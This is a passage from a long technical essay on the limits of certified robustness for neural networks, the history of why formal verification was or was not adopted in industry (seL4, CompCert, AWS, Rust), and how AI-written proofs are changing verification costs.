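Rounding can also invalidate certificates on models that nobody has tampered with. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius. When they measured the size of each change with ordinary software, they succeeded in up to 15% of attempts against a neural network for handwritten digits and more than 50% against random linear classifiers. Their success rates were lower, but not zero, when they ruled out rounding errors in that measurement.

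Many of these attacks exploit tiny errors, so they matter more to whether the guarantee is true than to everyday security. Reducing the radius slightly doesn't reliably fix this, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues could sometimes attack a radius reduced by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

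Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. They replaced the power method, which approaches the norm from below, with Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and leaves the other unchanged has a norm of 2. Starting from a vector halfway between the two directions, the power method estimates the norm as 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Gram iteration starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm, then repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and takes the matching root. Its estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, all above the norm, so the program can stop at any point and still have a safe bound.

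With the verified certifier, certified accuracy was only 0.01 points lower than the unverified software reported on handwritten digits and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10. Computing the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop, but this is done only once, and certifying each answer then took about 8 milliseconds. However, the certifier handles only simple, fully connected networks, and the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of just 57.7%. The proof also doesn't fully cover the running system, because the specification assumes exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its results.

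### What real attackers do

Even a perfect certifier would protect only against attackers who keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling example. They sorted realistic attackers by what they need to preserve:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will accept cropping or a large border.
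- Someone who tries to enter a building despite a face recognition system can wear any disguise that doesn't alarm the guards.
- Spammers and malware authors can build a message or program from scratch, as long as it delivers its content.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

Adversarial stop signs are the most common motivating example in the research. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

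They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. This takes ten pictures on average against an ImageNet classifier that is 90% accurate, but only two to three against the largest LipNeXt network, which has a clean accuracy of 57.0%. The certified model's lower accuracy therefore makes it easier to attack when any mistake is enough for the attacker.

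Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote a passage dissenting from part of this argument. In his view, security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A developer should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose the model accordingly.

We can make that estimate concrete for certified models by assuming, in certification's favor, that every attack fools the ordinary model and every attacker stays within a radius of 36/255. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network then has higher guaranteed accuracy than the ordinary model once attackers supply more than about 8% of the inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 44%. Few companies face anything close to that share of attacks, although a lower threshold would make sense where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

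### Whether norm certificates are still worthwhile

Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that users will misunderstand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples may neglect monitoring and other defences, and end up less secure than it would be without a certificate. They accept that partial protection has value but think the way researchers present certificates makes this misunderstanding likely. They offer no study of users who were misled, and such a study would be hard to do with so few deployments.

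Mangal and colleagues defend certification for two main reasons. First, they regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement. A real attacker who can rotate a picture or cover part of it can usually make tiny pixel changes too, so a model that fails against those changes is not secure against the wider threat. Second, they see no way to specify the wider threat exactly. A second network could be used to check whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless.

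Their other argument is that proof ends the cycle of attack and defence. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. No later attack can disprove a sound certificate, because the certificate covers every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented yet.

Both arguments hold, but they are better reasons to research certified models than to buy them. Meeting a minimum requirement matters little to a company whose attackers have easier options, and the cycle of attack and defence ends only inside the certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues continued it with changes outside the radius. Norm robustness might still be valuable if it carried over to other kinds of change. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it did, while Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences failed against other attacks. In one of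 their tests, drawing random lines across handwritten digits fooled a leading adversarially trained network after a median of six attempts.

The mismatch between certificates and real threats helps explain why companies ignore Lipschitz certificates even though they take little computing. It also fits that the LHCb experiment at CERN uses a Lipschitz model, because a norm describes the experiment's measurement errors well. But LHCb also lost no accuracy, so the case can't show which advantage mattered more.

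The mismatch between the attacks that certificates cover and the ones that matter in practice is probably not the direct reason many companies don't use them. Most of the teams in Mink and colleagues' interviews hadn't thought about attackers, so they hadn't rejected certificates on those grounds. The mismatch is more likely to deter people who have thought about attackers, such as security teams and regulators. For photographs, it probably matters about as much as lost accuracy and more than compute, since a company would give up correct answers every day for protection against an attack that few have seen. If that is right, certificates should spread first among systems with a few physically meaningful inputs, such as sensors and controllers, even if accuracy on ImageNet improves.

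## How formal methods were adopted in software and hardware

Certified models are only about ten years old, so companies may simply need more time to adopt them. Computer scientists began developing formal methods for ordinary programs and circuits in the 1960s. Industry has since adopted some of these methods widely, used others only for a few special systems, and ignored the rest.

### Early hopes and doubts

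Many early researchers thought that programs could not grow much larger without proofs. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, later reviewed that expectation in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996). The code that professional programmers delivered contained one to ten errors per thousand lines, so a million-line program would contain at least a thousand errors, any of which could in principle disrupt the whole system.

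De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was bound to fail. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. Errors can survive even this scrutiny. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would give a program's verification the same scrutiny, and imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification that no colleague would ever read.

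They also argued that the specification of a system like a payroll program can be as long as the system itself and may change every day, and that each change can invalidate the proof. A sorting algorithm can be specified in one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, in order. But the French national railway's payroll program had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates.

Some practitioners were relieved. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper had explained why he should not look for proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, who later created the specification language TLA+, objected in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper offered a false choice between ignoring verification and accepting a naive version of it, though he conceded that the naive version had quite a few supporters.

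The argument about readers is much weaker now, because a small program checks the proof and people only need to trust that program. The argument about specifications has held up much better. *KerSpecGen* (2025), a paper on operating system kernels, still describes writing the specification as the bottleneck that all such projects share.

By 1996 software had grown very large without proofs of correctness, and telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code. Hoare cites MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths linked to computers, which attributed only about ten to software errors. For this reliability, Hoare credits design reviews, testing, the repair of errors that customers found, and deliberate over-engineering. In one system, for instance, extra programs found and reset suspicious entries in the main tables, which raised the average time between crashes from hours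 to months.

Hoare also explains why the remaining errors did so little harm. Suppose customers report 100 new errors a year, each of which will not recur for 5,000 years. The program then contains about 500,000 such errors, and a thousand years of repairs would remove only a fifth of them. A proof could rule out all 500,000, but customers would hardly notice.

Hoare's explanation assumes that errors turn up by chance. An attacker searches for inputs that ordinary users never produce, just as they would search for adversarial examples, which are rare among random changes to a picture. The explanation is therefore much weaker for security than for everyday reliability. It still describes most of the industry. *Software quality*, a 2018 blog post, repeated Hoare's question two decades later and noted that systems had become far larger while formal methods had not caught on.

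### Security evaluations that required proofs

In 1983 the US Department of Defense tried to create demand for proofs by publishing criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. For the highest class, A1, a developer had to write a mathematical model of the security policy, such as a rule that nobody may read documents above their clearance. The developer then had to show by formal argument that the system's top-level design obeyed the model, and show less formally that the code matched the design.

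Companies paid for this work themselves, hoping to sell to the government. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, in the mid-1980s. *Conference Reports*, an account of a 1989 security conference, describes Gemini Computers' work on a second candidate, GEMSOS, and other teams' attempts to automate the labour-intensive proofs. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on an A1 kernel of about 50,000 lines for its VAX computers. It cancelled the product in 1990, while customers were testing it, because it expected too few sales.

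The Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, has seven levels of assurance and requires a formally verified design only at the highest, EAL7. Very few products have reached that level. The best-known are data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction and have very short specifications. Governments at first agreed to recognise one another's certificates only up to the fourth level, so a company gained little abroad from certifying a product at a higher level.

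Both schemes defined what a proof should look like, but neither required most buyers to ask for one. Government departments could choose a cheaper, more capable system from a lower class.

### Chip design after the Pentium bug

Intel had a stronger reason to pay for proofs after 1994, when a mathematician found that its Pentium processor sometimes made errors in division. The circuit looked up intermediate guesses in a table, and five entries were missing. Intel offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million.

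Testing could not have ruled out such errors. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a machine that tried a billion pairs per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A proof can cover every pair, and an international standard had set out a short specification for arithmetic in 1985. Intel and its competitors began to formally verify their arithmetic circuits. For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel's engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying the part of the processor that executes instructions. They used formal verification for that part in place of the usual coverage-driven tests.

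Chip makers also can't easily correct a mistake after sale. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) names this as the main difference from software, which can be patched. It cites an estimated cost of $700 million for a later Intel error, in the Sandy Bridge chipset, and estimates that testing and formal verification together take more than half of the effort in modern circuit design. A chip maker that adds proofs is therefore redirecting an existing budget. Cadence and Synopsys, two of the main suppliers of design software, build formal verification into their products, so engineers can use it without changing suppliers.

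### Driverless trains and aircraft software

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 without drivers, so nobody on board could brake if a software error put trains at risk of collision. Matra Transport built the control system for RATP, the city's transport operator, which had already used formal methods on a suburban line. Matra's engineers wrote the safety-critical part with the B method. They started from an abstract model of what the software must guarantee and refined it in steps until they could translate it into code. Each step produced small logical statements to prove.

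The model had about 115,000 lines and produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. Software automatically proved about 92% of the model's 27,800 statements, and the engineers proved the rest by hand in about seven person-months. They reported no errors in the code during later tests or in service. Their successors used the same method for New York's Canarsie line and the shuttle at Paris–Roissy airport, among others. The European railway standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods for the most safety-critical software, but a supplier may justify another approach.

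In aviation, the analyser Astrée proves a more limited property, that a program written in C can't divide by zero, read outside an array or produce a number too large to store. Like bound propagation in a neural network, it pushes ranges of possible values through the program. Researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris developed it with Airbus and adapted it to the company's style of flight software to avoid false alarms. In 2003 it analysed 132,000 lines of flight control code for the A340 in 80 minutes on an ordinary computer and found no possible errors of this kind. Airbus's engineers did not have to write a specification, because the C language already defines which operations are errors.

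Airlines can't fly an aircraft that regulators have not approved, and manufacturers spend heavily on tests to obtain that approval. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard, has explained how manufacturers can use proofs in place of some of those tests. Sources disagree about whether formal methods are required. Ter Beek and colleagues call them an expected and required part of developing safety-critical aircraft. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, write that safety standards do not require them even at the highest levels. DO-333 supports the second view, since it accepts proofs but does not require them.

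### Microsoft's driver verifier

Drivers are programs that let an operating system control devices such as printers. Outside companies write most Windows drivers. In the early 2000s, faulty drivers caused most Windows crashes, and customers blamed Microsoft. Microsoft's researchers built SLAM, which checks whether a driver obeys the rules for calling Windows. For example, a driver must not request a lock it already holds, because it would then wait for itself forever.

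SLAM first replaces the driver with a simplified version that tracks only a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the driver holds the lock. If the simplified version breaks a rule, SLAM checks whether the real driver could do the same. If not, SLAM adds the missing fact and tries again. Microsoft paid for the tool and wrote the rules once for thousands of drivers, so a driver's developer only had to run the program.

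Microsoft released the tool to outside developers as Static Driver Verifier. The company has since replaced it in its driver kit with CodeQL, which searches code for known patterns of error but does not prove that no errors remain. Even a company that has adopted proofs can go back to a weaker method that is easier to maintain.

### CompCert, seL4 and the HACMS programme

Two public research projects went much further and proved that a whole program does what it should. One produced CompCert, a compiler, which translates C into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute Inria, proved that the instructions always behave as the C program prescribes. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the code and proof together have 42,000 lines and took three person-years.

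seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory. The Australian research institute NICTA wanted a core that other software could rely on even under attack. In 2009, as Kleppmann (2025) recalls in *Prediction*, it consisted of 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. According to Fisher and colleagues, 11 of those years went into the proof and nine into better tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only two. At half a person-day per line, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

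Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took so much less work. Its specification is short because the output only has to behave like the input, while a kernel's specification has to describe everything the kernel should do. CompCert also works in more than ten separate passes, and Leroy could prove each one correct on its own. The parts of a microkernel depend on one another too closely to be verified separately.

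Neither system is much slower than its competitors. Passing a message takes 227 processor cycles in seL4, compared with 206 in a similar kernel without a proof. Code compiled with CompCert runs 7% to 12% slower than code compiled with GCC at its usual optimization settings. Proofs do not slow a program down, but each optimization needs its own proof, so researchers tend to stop optimizing once the program is fast enough.

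DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to make vehicles resistant to hacking. Researchers had shown in 2011 that they could take over a car through its telephone connection or even a doctored music file. HACMS began with a small quadcopter, and a team of professional attackers soon took control of it in flight. DARPA's researchers then rewrote most of its software, about 80,000 lines, and proved several properties, including that the quadcopter ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that a valid message, once received, always reaches the motor controller. An attacker could still jam the radio to prevent messages from being received.

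The attackers had six weeks and all the source code, and they failed to break in. In the next round, DARPA gave them full control of an unverified camera program on the same computer as the flight software, and seL4 isolated the two. They destroyed the camera program but could not affect the flight. Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people, passed the same kind of test, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof, but they tested whether the proved properties were the ones that mattered, which the proofs did not. DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct.

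Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would then start requiring proofs and that contractors would reuse their new skills for civilian products such as pacemakers. The Orange Book had relied on much the same mechanism thirty years earlier.

### Amazon Web Services and web browsers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, adopted formal methods without a regulatory requirement or a research grant. Its engineers found that tests missed subtle design errors, because a large service can enter more states than anyone can test. At AWS's scale, even an event that happens once in a million operations happens constantly. From 2011, the engineers described new designs in the specification language TLA+ and used a program called a model checker to explore the possible sequences of events. In the database DynamoDB, the model checker found an error that could lose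 data, but only after 35 steps in a particular order. By 2014, teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and engineers typically needed two or three weeks to learn it. The method checks a model of the design, so programmers can still make mistakes when they write the code.

Later tools gave stronger guarantees. Ter Beek and colleagues, who include an AWS engineer, describe three:

- **Zelkova** analyses the rules that control access to a customer's data. It translates them into logic and determines, for example, whether any outsider could read a folder. By late 2022 it was answering more than a billion logical queries a day. Customers don't need to write specifications, because the program shows them who has access and they mark each case as intended or not.
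- **s2n-bignum** is a library of arithmetic for encryption. Its developers proved that it computes the right results and that its running time reveals nothing about secret keys. It is at least as fast as competing libraries.
- **Dafny**, the language in which Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier, helped engineers to prove that everyone who reads a file in the storage service S3 sees the latest version. The proofs run again whenever the engineers change the system.

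Byron Cook, who founded the group, recalls that many AWS managers were still sceptical in 2016. AWS also remains an exception. The blog post *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) names only AWS and the database company MongoDB as active users and says that few other technology companies verify their software. At those that do, researchers usually provide the proofs as a special service.

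Web browsers have brought verified code to far more people. In 2017 Mozilla replaced part of the encryption code in Firefox with faster code from HACL*, a verified library by researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Google added verified arithmetic from an MIT project to Chrome soon afterwards. Encryption suits verification because an error can expose every user at once, and because the functions are short and their mathematical definitions hardly change. Fisher and colleagues list an example from another project that has 407 lines of code and 14,400 lines of proof, and runs as fast as a standard library. Public and corporate research budgets had already paid for the proofs, so the browser makers only had to swap one function for another.

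### Why type systems and Rust spread

Type systems are the most widespread formal method, though few programmers think of them as proof. A type system labels each value in a program, for instance as a number or a piece of text, and the compiler rejects operations that don't fit the labels. If the compiler accepts the program, it has proved that a class of mistakes can't occur. Hoare called type checking a triumph of theory. Fisher and colleagues place formal methods on a scale from type systems, which take the least effort and give the weakest guarantees, to proofs like seL4's.

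The programming language Rust extends this idea to memory. In C, a program can mistakenly use a piece of memory after releasing it, when an attacker may already have put something else there. Rust gives every piece of memory one owner. Other parts of the program may borrow the memory, but only while the owner exists, and no part may change it while others are reading it. The compiler checks these rules every time it builds the program.

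Rust's first stable version appeared in 2015, and Microsoft, Google and the developers of Linux have since adopted it for parts of their operating systems. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its programmers wrote more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages.

This guarantee spread for several reasons. The language's designers wrote the specification once, and it applies to every program. The compiler finds the proof or points to the line at fault. A team can begin with one new component and leave its old code alone. Programmers who can't satisfy the rules can mark a section as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. They also benefit immediately. Google found that its Rust code needed less time in review than its C++ code, and that engineers had to roll back Rust changes less often.

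Rust's guarantee is weak, since a payroll program that pays every employee twice can still satisfy all of the language's rules. But it is still useful because it rules out errors that attackers often exploit.

Facebook made a similar choice with Infer, which looks for two kinds of error: missing values and resources the code never releases. Fisher and colleagues report that Infer takes four hours to check the company's complete phone apps but less than ten minutes to check a single change. It can therefore check each change before a developer adds it to the product.

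### What practitioners and experts report

Surveys give some idea of why stronger methods have not spread in the same way. Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 respondents, half of whom had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants. Respondents rated scalability as the toughest obstacle, followed by a lack of skills and education. Experienced respondents rated scalability as tough more often than beginners did, so the concern does not come from ignorance. Those who planned to reduce their use of formal methods complained most about the tools. Few had taken up formal methods because of a regulator, and personal interest was the most common motive.

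Of the 170 leading experts invited to take part in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), 130 replied. The table lists some of the possible reasons for low adoption in industry and how many experts chose each.

| Limiting factor | Experts who chose it (%) |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5 |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9 |
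| Poor fit with industrial design processes | 66.9 |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8 |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3 |
| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2 |
| Poor fit with standard certification processes | 46.9 |
| Too costly, with no immediate benefit | 26.9 |
| Too slow for commercial deadlines | 17.7 |
| Other approaches work better | 13.1 |
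| Formal methods focus on the wrong problems | 7.7 |

Kleppmann's explanation is mainly economic: for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs instead of the developer. Only about a quarter of the experts chose cost, but training, a steep learning curve and poor tools also cost a company money. The experts have devoted their careers to formal methods, so they may be slow to conclude that the methods address the wrong problems.

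Survey respondents were fairly confident that formal methods pay off. About 59% expected a profit in the medium and long term, 15% expected an immediate profit, and 2% expected none. There is little hard evidence either way. Ter Beek and colleagues know of just one proper cost-benefit analysis, for railways.

The obstacles to adoption have changed slowly. Gleirscher and Marmsoler reached nearly the same conclusions as a British survey from about 1992, including that the notation is difficult and that people resist new working habits. Use may still be growing in organizations that have already adopted formal methods. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people, of whom 18 said their organization's use had increased over five years and two said it had fallen.

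All these samples over-represent people who already care about formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that only 1% to 2% of the people they reached responded. The surveys can help identify the problems users have, but they provide little evidence about the many companies that never considered a proof.

### Conditions that the adopted cases share

Five conditions recur in the cases that spread. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met them.

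| Case | Short, stable specification | Little proof work for the user | Reuse | Costly failure or mandate | Little loss of speed or features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book A1 systems | Partly | No | Little | Partly | No |
| Chip arithmetic | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Metro line 14 | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Astrée | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's driver verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
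| seL4 | No | Yes, for the kernel itself | Yes | In some uses | Yes |
| Access rules at AWS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption in browsers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rust | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A short and stable specification matters because people have to write it and agree on it, and because every change can require new proofs. Division, encryption and the rules of a programming language can be specified this way, unlike the payroll of the French railway. Among the successes, only seL4 lacked such a specification, and as a result it needed far more work per line than CompCert.

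Automation and reuse can partly replace each other. Repeating 20 person-years of work for each customer of seL4 would have been impractical, but NICTA did the work once, and anyone can now use the kernel. Static Driver Verifier had to analyse a different program each time, so it needed to be automatic. Reuse has limits, because a proof in one system often can't be used as part of a proof in another. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* reports that C alone has dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions. Galois contributed to HACMS and sells verification work, but it still describes verified systems as rare, expensive and mostly isolated.

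A failure persuades a company to adopt formal methods only if it harms the company itself. Intel had to replace its chips, and faulty drivers from other companies damaged Microsoft's reputation. Most software developers leave their users to bear the losses from errors. Fisher and colleagues suggest that verification could become a good investment if the law made developers liable for the damage. A mandate can also persuade companies, but the Orange Book shows that it has to bind the buyers. Railway and aviation rules leave the choice of method open, but they work better because nobody may run a train or fly an aircraft without approval.

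Failing the last condition is nearly enough on its own to prevent adoption. Customers of the adopted systems gave up very little speed, and some gained speed. Most customers refused to give up features for the security of the A1 systems. CERN's LHCb networks, which lost no accuracy, fit the same pattern.

### A compiler that met the conditions and did not spread

CompCert is a good test because it meets nearly all of the five conditions. Its specification is concise. Its users run it like any other compiler and don't have to prove anything. One proof covers every program they compile, and the compiled code runs at most 12% slower than GCC's at common settings. A compiler error can also be serious, since it can introduce a fault into a correct program.

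In 2011 John Regehr and others reported finding 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. They found a few in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover or that were assumed to be correct. After six years of processor time, they had found no errors in the verified part.

Some developers of safety-critical software use CompCert. The German engine maker MTU, for example, has used it for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power stations. But almost all other C programmers still use GCC or Clang.

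Hoare's account of reliability offers one explanation. Millions of people use ordinary compilers, so the errors that remain rarely affect anyone, and when programmers find a fault, the cause is nearly always in their own code. Switching to CompCert also has drawbacks. It accepts only a subset of C, and in 2017 it still lacked support for programs that do several things at once. Companies need a paid licence for commercial use. Aircraft manufacturers still have to satisfy the authorities that the compiler is suitable, even if it comes with a proof.

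RockSalt failed to spread, perhaps for a related reason. It checked whether code from a website was safe to run inside a browser, which Google's own checker already did. RockSalt had about 100 lines of code and a 10,000-line proof, took less than two person-years to build, and ran faster than Google's checker. It remained a research prototype, and Google later abandoned the browser feature it was meant to protect.

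These cases suggest that adoption also depends on two other conditions. The proof has to prevent failures that users notice and existing methods don't prevent, and the verified product has to easily replace the old one. CompCert met neither condition for most programmers. Verified encryption met both, since it protected against attackers and Mozilla could replace a single function.

Adding conditions after each failure makes the list fit past cases better but doesn't make it better at predicting new ones. The cases are also a biased sample. Ter Beek and colleagues set out to show successes and chose examples from their own expertise, and companies seldom publish accounts of verification projects they abandoned. Of the eight verified systems that Fisher and colleagues compare, only seL4 and CompCert had got beyond the research stage by 2017. The others included a web browser that ran 24% slower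 than the unverified version and a hypervisor (a program that lets several operating systems share a computer) that slowed down by up to a factor of two.

The bias from studying only successes probably affects some conditions more than others. Companies that lost too much speed or money would have stopped early and left no case to study, so the successes can't show how much loss a company would tolerate. They also can't show how often projects that meet all the conditions succeed. Estimating that would require following every verification project from its start, including the ones that failed, and nobody seems to have done so.

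## What proofs written by AI change

In most of these projects, experts had to write the hardest proofs by hand. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would take over this work and bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. His argument has four premises:

- The effort of writing proofs was the main barrier.
- Language models are becoming able to write them.
- A model's mistakes do little harm, because a small checking program rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.
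- Programmers need a way to trust AI-written code without reading it, and a proof would provide one.

*Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* had made a similar case four months earlier by comparing verification to chess and Go. Finding a proof means searching for a text that the checker accepts, and the checker always returns a clear yes or no. Nobody has to read the text, so it can be as long and clumsy as necessary.

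### Whether proof effort was the main barrier

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also argues that the work of writing proofs by hand keeps verified software out of everyday engineering more than any gap in the theory does. In the logics that experts use for concurrent programs, one small proof step can take hours or days. This explanation fits the history of seL4 but not that of CompCert, which most programmers ignored even though they could use it without proving anything.

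In the 2020 survey of formal methods experts, far more respondents blamed poor training and tools than cost. AI may ease those problems too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes moving a large proof between two proof languages, from Rocq to Lean. When one author switched the project over, the other barely noticed, because both worked by talking to an AI agent. But both are specialists, and a beginner might not know what to ask for.

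The premise therefore holds best for organizations that wanted a proof but couldn't afford one, because a lower price gives other organizations no new reason to want one.

### How well models write proofs

Researchers test models in several proof languages. In Dafny and Verus (a similar tool for Rust), the programmer adds conditions and hints to the code, and an automatic solver fills in the rest of the proof. In Lean, the programmer has to write out more of the reasoning. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests models on the same algorithms in all three languages and finds that they do best in Dafny. They often get the syntax wrong in Verus and tend to cite nonexistent theorems in Lean.

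The table shows how much the scores depend on the task.

| Benchmark | Task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Restore missing hints in an existing program | About 89% for the best single model |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, medium difficulty | Write and prove a solution to a competition problem | 52% |
| Vero | Complete a whole verified code repository | 24% of runs |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | Produce a specification, Rust code and a proof | 7.8% |

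The DafnyBench figure comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which reports an original best score of about 68%. At least one of the tested models solved about 96% of the problems. *AxDafny* (2026) reports the result on competition problems, and *Vero* (2026) reports 82 complete solutions in 344 runs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) obtained the 7.8% with seven cooperating agents. They cite 5.5% for GPT-5.5 on the same problems, but the two tests allowed different numbers of attempts and repairs.

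Models are thus good at completing a proof when the program and its specification already exist, and much weaker when they have to produce all three. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* warns that models may have memorized public test problems, which would inflate their scores. The scores may also understate what is now possible, because researchers have since used stronger models, and an expert who guides an agent for weeks can achieve far more than a single automated run.

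### Systems verified largely by AI

Progress on real systems has been faster than the benchmarks suggest. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, then new, could complete many difficult proof steps but needed a human project manager. In April 2026, *PROMISE* still described AI-assisted proof as far from scaling to large verification projects. Five months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich published their proof of a complete operating system kernel.

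The kernel, xv6, is a teaching system from MIT with 6,657 lines of code that was not designed for verification. The main theorem specifies what may appear on the screen. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. This must hold however the processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails at any moment.

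The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus computer rental. The two researchers gave the agents 6,058 instructions with a median length of 13 words. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs, about 190 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. The $3,000 excludes the researchers' time, which was about seven person-months even if both worked full time, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's slightly larger kernel. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties.

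Companies have applied the same approach to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, small programs that pass test inputs to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), no input under 64 megabytes can make these programs crash or misuse memory, provided that the hardware and operating system behave as the proofs assume.

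The modelled processor was of a type called RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports an end-to-end proof for a program on x86, which is harder to model but much more widely used.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents verified core protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, while *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agents generated about 6.5 million. The work took four weeks, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026). The proof covered a small test program for two-person conversations, not Signal's whole library.

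Reported savings on smaller projects are similar. Lean (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the ownership rules of Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written and verified by agents, estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. These estimates compare a real project with an imagined one, so the exact savings are uncertain, but they are too large for that to matter much.

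Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that OpenAI checked its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. An old rule of thumb allows 40 hours for a textbook page. If a page of research needed 20 times as long, the same task would take people about 132,800 hours.

### What a checker misses

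A checker reliably rejects invalid proofs, but it accepts valid proofs of nearly empty claims. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, gets it through Dafny's checker and translates it into Python. They tried it ten times on each of 164 small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those had any postcondition, a statement of what the result must satisfy. For the others, Dafny had proved, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer would be right.

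A proof also depends on a model of the machine that runs the program, and the checker cannot verify that the model is accurate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with real and simulated computers in 77 tests and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one was serious because the disk in their model carried out requests strictly in order, while the simulated disk could reorder them. They had to change the model and then part of the proof.

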